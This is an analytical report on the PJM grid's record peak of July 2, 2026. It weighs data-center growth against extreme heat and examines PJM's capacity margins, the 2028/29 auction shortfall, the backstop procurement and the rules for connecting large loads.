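The best argument that data centers were decisive is a comparison of July 2, 2026 with the day of the 2006 record. Both days were exceptionally hot, so heat does not explain why demand was higher in 2026. The table splits each unrestricted peak into demand from data centers, other demand in an ordinary summer, and extra demand from unusual heat. It uses PJM's forecast of 156,373 MW as ordinary demand for 2026 and treats data-center load in 2006 as zero.

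| Part of the peak | August 2, 2006 (MW) | July 2, 2026 (MW) | Change (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers | about 0 | 9,350 to 11,050 | +9,350 to +11,050 |
| Other demand in ordinary weather | 154,054 | 145,323 to 147,023 | −8,731 to −7,031 |
| Extra demand from unusual heat | 12,875 | 11,785 | −1,090 |
| Total | 166,929 | 168,158 (preliminary) | +1,229 |

Demand from other customers fell by 7,000 MW or more, for the same reasons that demand stayed flat in the years after 2006, but growth in data centers more than offset the drop. The heat added slightly less load than in 2006, although PJM's load-weighted temperature set a record on July 2. If data centers had not grown since 2006, demand would not have broken the 2006 record, even in this heat.

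The split depends on PJM's forecast being a good measure of ordinary demand. The forecast was a good measure in 2025, when it was about 154,000 MW and the normalized peak was 153,870 MW.

July 1 is the best evidence that heat was decisive. The same data centers were running that day, but load peaked about 4 GW below the record. The difference came from July 2 being 2°F hotter and from another day of accumulated heat.

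Heat also explains most of the increase from 2025. PJM's unrestricted peak rose by about 7.5 GW between June 2025 and July 2026, or 5.5 GW if customers delivered only two-thirds of their reductions. Data centers added between 1.2 and 2.9 GW over that year. Their growth over two years added 2.3 to 4 GW, only as much load as an extra 1 to 1.6°F of heat would have added at the rate seen in early July.

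Removing either the unusual heat or the data centers would have lowered demand by around 10,000 MW, several times the margin over the record. The heat better explains why the record fell on July 2, but data centers better explain why 2026 could challenge a 20-year-old record at all, and their contribution, unlike the heat's, will remain in a mild summer.

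## Does PJM have enough capacity for peaks of this size?

PJM had barely enough supply for July 2, 2026, even after it cut exports and paid customers to use less. In 2026 it forecast that demand would nearly reach that day's level in an ordinary summer by 2028. The capacity it has bought for that year is 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of data-center load, so the real shortfall may be much smaller.

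### The May outlook and July 2

In May, PJM counted about 180,200 MW of generating capacity and 7,800 MW of demand response against an expected peak of 156,400 MW. Together they exceed the expected peak by 31,600 MW, or 20%. The table shows how much of that margin is left after average summer outages, and how much was left on July 2.

| | Expected peak, average outages (MW) | July 2 (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
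| Generating capacity listed in May | 180,200 | 180,200 |
| Forced outages | −12,800 | −18,363 |
| Demand before paid reductions | −156,400 | −168,158 (preliminary) |
| Demand response | +7,800 | +6,113 (expected) |
| Left over | 18,800 | −208 |

The result for July 2 doesn't depend on how much customers cut their use, because if they cut less than 6,113 MW, demand before reductions was lower by the shortfall.

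PJM met the load and reported no reserve shortage that evening, so it can't have been 208 MW short. It must have had supply that the outlook leaves out. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists 187,022 MW of generation inside its territory for 2026/27, almost 7,000 MW more than the outlook. Wind and solar plants may also have produced more than the outlook assumes.

The two results differ by about 19,000 MW. Higher demand accounts for 62% of that, outages for 29% and smaller expected reductions for 9%. But PJM had planned for demand as high as 169,100 MW. In that most extreme scenario, it would have had 6,100 MW to spare with average outages and full demand response. The extra outages on July 2 totaled 5,563 MW, enough to use up nearly all of that margin.

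The calculation also counts every megawatt equally, although the AP South transmission interface was at its limit on July 2 and solar output fell before net load peaked. The EEA2 was partly a formality, since PJM needed it to call on emergency demand response. The outlook had warned that PJM would use emergency procedures in extreme heat or if many plants broke down.

### Mid-July, September and October

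In the second heat wave, hourly load peaked at a preliminary 159,021 MW on July 15. PJM issued EEA1 alerts but did not declare an EEA2 or call on demand response, and it kept exporting about 6,000 MW to MISO. Demand before any paid cuts was 7,000 to 9,000 MW lower than on July 2. Metered load was only about 3,000 MW lower because customers were being paid to cut their use on July 2.

According to Dajewski, thick smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada was a major reason temperatures were 2 to 7°F below the day-ahead forecast. Load had risen by about 2.5 GW per degree in early July, so the smoke may have prevented a second emergency for PJM. The smoke also made PJM's solar forecasting harder.

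PJM did need demand response in September, at much lower loads. The article *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes two hot spells, in which load peaked at about 152,800 MW on September 1 and just under 127,000 MW on September 17. This table repeats the subtraction for each peak, excluding any demand response that PJM could still have called. The outage figures for July 15 and September are the highest of each hot spell, so the true remainders at the peaks may have been larger.

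| Peak | Metered load (MW) | Outages (MW) | Left from 180,200 MW | Demand response called |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2 | about 162,045 | 18,363 | −208 | All load management |
| July 15 | 159,021 | 17,707 | 3,472 | None |
| September 1 | about 152,800 | 15,502 | 11,898 | Selected customers |
| September 17 | about 127,000 | 37,916 | 15,284 | Selected customers |

PJM called on customers to cut their electricity use on both September days, when it had far more capacity left over than on July 15. Neither the size of the peak nor the margin across all of PJM explains why it did so.

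Planned maintenance partly explains September 17. Plant owners do repairs in spring and fall, when demand is usually low, and more than a fifth of PJM's capacity was out of service by September 18. Dajewski told PJM's members that "we can't simply defer them indefinitely". A plant is more likely to break down in January if it skips maintenance in September.

Maintenance explains less about September 1, when outages were lower than in July. PJM Inside Lines attributes that day's measures to power exports to hotter neighboring grids and to transmission limits that kept some plants from delivering their full output. As in July, the congested zones were around Washington and in Maryland and Virginia, and the hardest hours came just after sunset.

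PJM used emergency procedures again on October 12–14, when temperatures in the region were up to 20°F above normal. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) quotes Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, as saying "two to three years ago, we would not have seen that". Pilong compared data-center load to "a rising sea level" because it is present at every hour. This constant load takes up some of the slack that plant owners rely on for maintenance.

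The annual peak is still useful for estimating how much capacity PJM needs in total, but it is a poor predictor of which days will be difficult, because that also depends on which plants are out, where they are and how much PJM is exporting.

### The capacity auction for 2028/29

On July 14, 2026, the day before the second heat wave peaked, PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW of capacity at auction for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. Some utilities arrange their own capacity outside the auction, which adds 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW is 6,831 MW below PJM's requirement of 156,013 MW.

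These are accredited megawatts, each of which represents more generating capacity than a megawatt in the May outlook. PJM credits each plant only with what it expects the plant to deliver when the grid is at greatest risk. On average, 1 MW of installed capacity counts as about 0.78 MW.

PJM sets the requirement so that supply shortages would force it to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average. For 2028/29, it calculates that this requires installed capacity 20% above the forecast peak. In accredited megawatts, the requirement is 0.9401 times the forecast peak (roughly 1.20 × 0.78). A requirement of 156,013 MW therefore implies a forecast peak of about 165,950 MW in a summer with ordinary weather, slightly above the 2006 record.

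Falling short does not mean that PJM will run out of power in 2028. PJM still has a reserve of 14.7%, which it describes as "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk". The history in the auction report puts this in perspective:

| Year from June | Price ($ per MW-day) | Target reserve | Reserve obtained | Auction total ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023/24 | 34.13 | 14.9% | 20.3% | 2.2 |
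| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 16.4 |

The target has risen by about five percentage points since 2023/24, so part of the shortfall comes from the higher target. In 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates plants, so earlier reserves are only roughly comparable.

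PJM bought enough capacity to meet its reserve target for 2026/27, the year that includes July 2, but still had to use most of its emergency steps. This can happen because PJM's standard counts demand response as supply and only limits how often customers lose power. It suggests that PJM will need such steps more often in 2028 if its forecast is right.

By a rough calculation, heat like that of July 2 could leave PJM almost 6,000 MW short in 2028/29, even with no reserves held. Unusual heat added about 11,800 MW to demand that day. Adding the same amount to a 165,950 MW peak would bring demand to about 177,700 MW. PJM has bought about 190,300 MW of installed capacity for 2028/29, including demand response. With 18,363 MW out of service, about 171,900 MW would be left, although PJM would again have some supply not counted here.

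### The price cap

PJM limited the capacity price to between $175 and $325 per MW-day under a FERC-approved agreement with the governors of its 13 states. Without a limit, the price would rise as supply became scarcer, which would encourage owners to build plants or keep old ones open.

The cap had little direct effect on how much capacity PJM bought. Sellers offered 139,595 MW, only 1,277 MW more than PJM accepted. Even if PJM had accepted every offer, it would have filled less than a fifth of the gap.

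The cap may have a larger indirect effect. PJM notes that a cap below its usual price curve can reduce investment, and developers who expect capped prices may never make an offer. One market observer quoted by Utility Dive said the caps and special purchases were leading to an "intervention doom loop". But PJM held this auction only about 23 months before the capacity year, instead of the usual three years or more. That is too little time to build most large plants, so a higher price would mainly have increased payments to the owners of existing ones.

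Customers already pay much more for capacity than they used to. Utility Dive cites an estimate by Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, an energy company, that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028. Not everyone pays the auction price, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts.

### Competing explanations for the shortfall

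PJM's chief executive, David Mills, said the auction results show that demand "continues to grow faster than electricity supply". PJM expects most of this growth to come from data centers. In a July letter, its board forecast about 70 GW of new large load by 2038 (Kasznica, Cooper and Landau, 2026, *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers*).

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, puts more of the blame on data centers. It reran past auctions without the load from existing and forecast data centers, and attributes $23.1 billion in costs to that load over the three auctions for 2025/26 to 2027/28. That is 49% of the three auctions' $47.2 billion total. Its estimate for the last auction alone is $6.5 billion.

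These estimates show how sensitive the price is to data centers, but not that data centers are the only cause. When supply is this tight, adding several thousand megawatts of power plants would also have lowered the price a lot, so the same kind of model could produce a similarly large number for slow construction.

There is good evidence that construction is slow. PJM bought only 317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades in the July auction. Wamsted blames the slow buildout of renewables and batteries, which is partly due to the wait for permission to connect to the grid. *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (Howland, 2026) describes one response, a faster review for up to 10 projects a year over two years. Each project must be at least 250 MW and able to start within three years, so many would arrive too late for the summer of 2028.

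Others point to retirements, which help explain why PJM has no cushion, but demand growth better explains why the gap opened now. Kasznica and colleagues cite the board's figure of roughly 15 GW of generation retired since 2022. PJM's auction report lists about 193,400 MW of installed generation for both 2022/23 and 2028/29, so new plants and upgrades have roughly replaced what closed. The replacements may supply less on a summer evening, since solar contributes little after sunset.

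The remaining explanation is that the forecasts are too high. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports warnings from PJM executives that utilities' data-center forecasts had grown to irrational levels. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls for stronger checks on the load that utilities report. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies disagreed that demand was weak and read PJM's January forecast cuts as delays, according to Utility Dive. They expected the next auctions to fall short anyway, and the July auction did.

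The case against the forecasts became stronger in the fall. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities lowered their large-load forecasts again and that Jefferies estimated PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW of extra capacity instead of about 6,800 MW. If lower forecasts account for the whole difference, PJM's forecast peak for 2028 would fall by about 6,600 MW. That would eliminate the shortage of almost 6,000 MW in the calculation above, though PJM would still be no better off than it was on July 2, 2026.

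Most of the 6,831 MW shortfall may therefore come from data centers that won't be running by 2028. The strain in 2026 came from load that already existed, so better forecasts would not have prevented it.

### The backstop procurement

PJM plans to fill the gap with a one-time purchase of new capacity called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. Its existing rules require a backstop auction only after three consecutive capacity auctions fall more than one percentage point below the target reserve. Two have done so, and PJM decided to proceed without waiting for the next auction, which is due in December 2026.

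PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the board's decision of July 27, starts from the auction shortfall and subtracts new supply that customers have arranged themselves. PJM planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. According to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026), FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about who would pay, and its chair called the situation a "mess". PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the plan but suspended it for five months.

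PJM filed a revised version on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives the new schedule: bidding from March 1 to 28, 2027, a final target on April 28 and results on May 10. Contracts could last up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day, 71% above the auction cap. At that price, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $130 million.

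Under the new proposal, PJM would divide the cost according to the growth in large loads between the actual 2026 summer peak and the forecast for 2028/29. Data-center load on July 2 would probably be the starting point for those charges.

### Rules for connecting large loads

In July, PJM proposed a plan for curtailing large customers that don't bring their own supply (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, FERC found that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate between customers. PJM therefore can't use those rules to make new data centers cut their use before existing demand response customers do.

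The market monitor wanted a stricter rule that would make large loads wait in a queue to connect until the grid had enough capacity and transmission to serve them. It filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025, which FERC denied, according to RTO Insider. A queue would protect existing customers better than curtailment would, but it could delay data centers for years even though the grid has spare power in most hours.

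PJM's latest plan, filed on November 16, would study new power plants and large customers together and cut study time from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) adds that large customers could choose new kinds of transmission service, including interim service during grid upgrades. At about the same time, other grid operators filed plans that focus on flexible load, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

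*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues that PJM's combined queue would slow both new plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members are large power buyers with an interest in connecting quickly. Even if Miller is wrong, the plan can do little to help by 2028, because PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, and projects would still need a year of study before construction.

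Data centers that can postpone some computing when power is short could help sooner, because this requires no new plants or lines. PJM is working on this with the company Emerald AI and several data centers, including an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia. If data centers drawing 10,000 MW could cut their use by a quarter for a few hours, they would free up 2,500 MW, about 40% of the reductions that providers expected on July 2. Much of the reduction would be in northern Virginia, where PJM had the most trouble delivering power.
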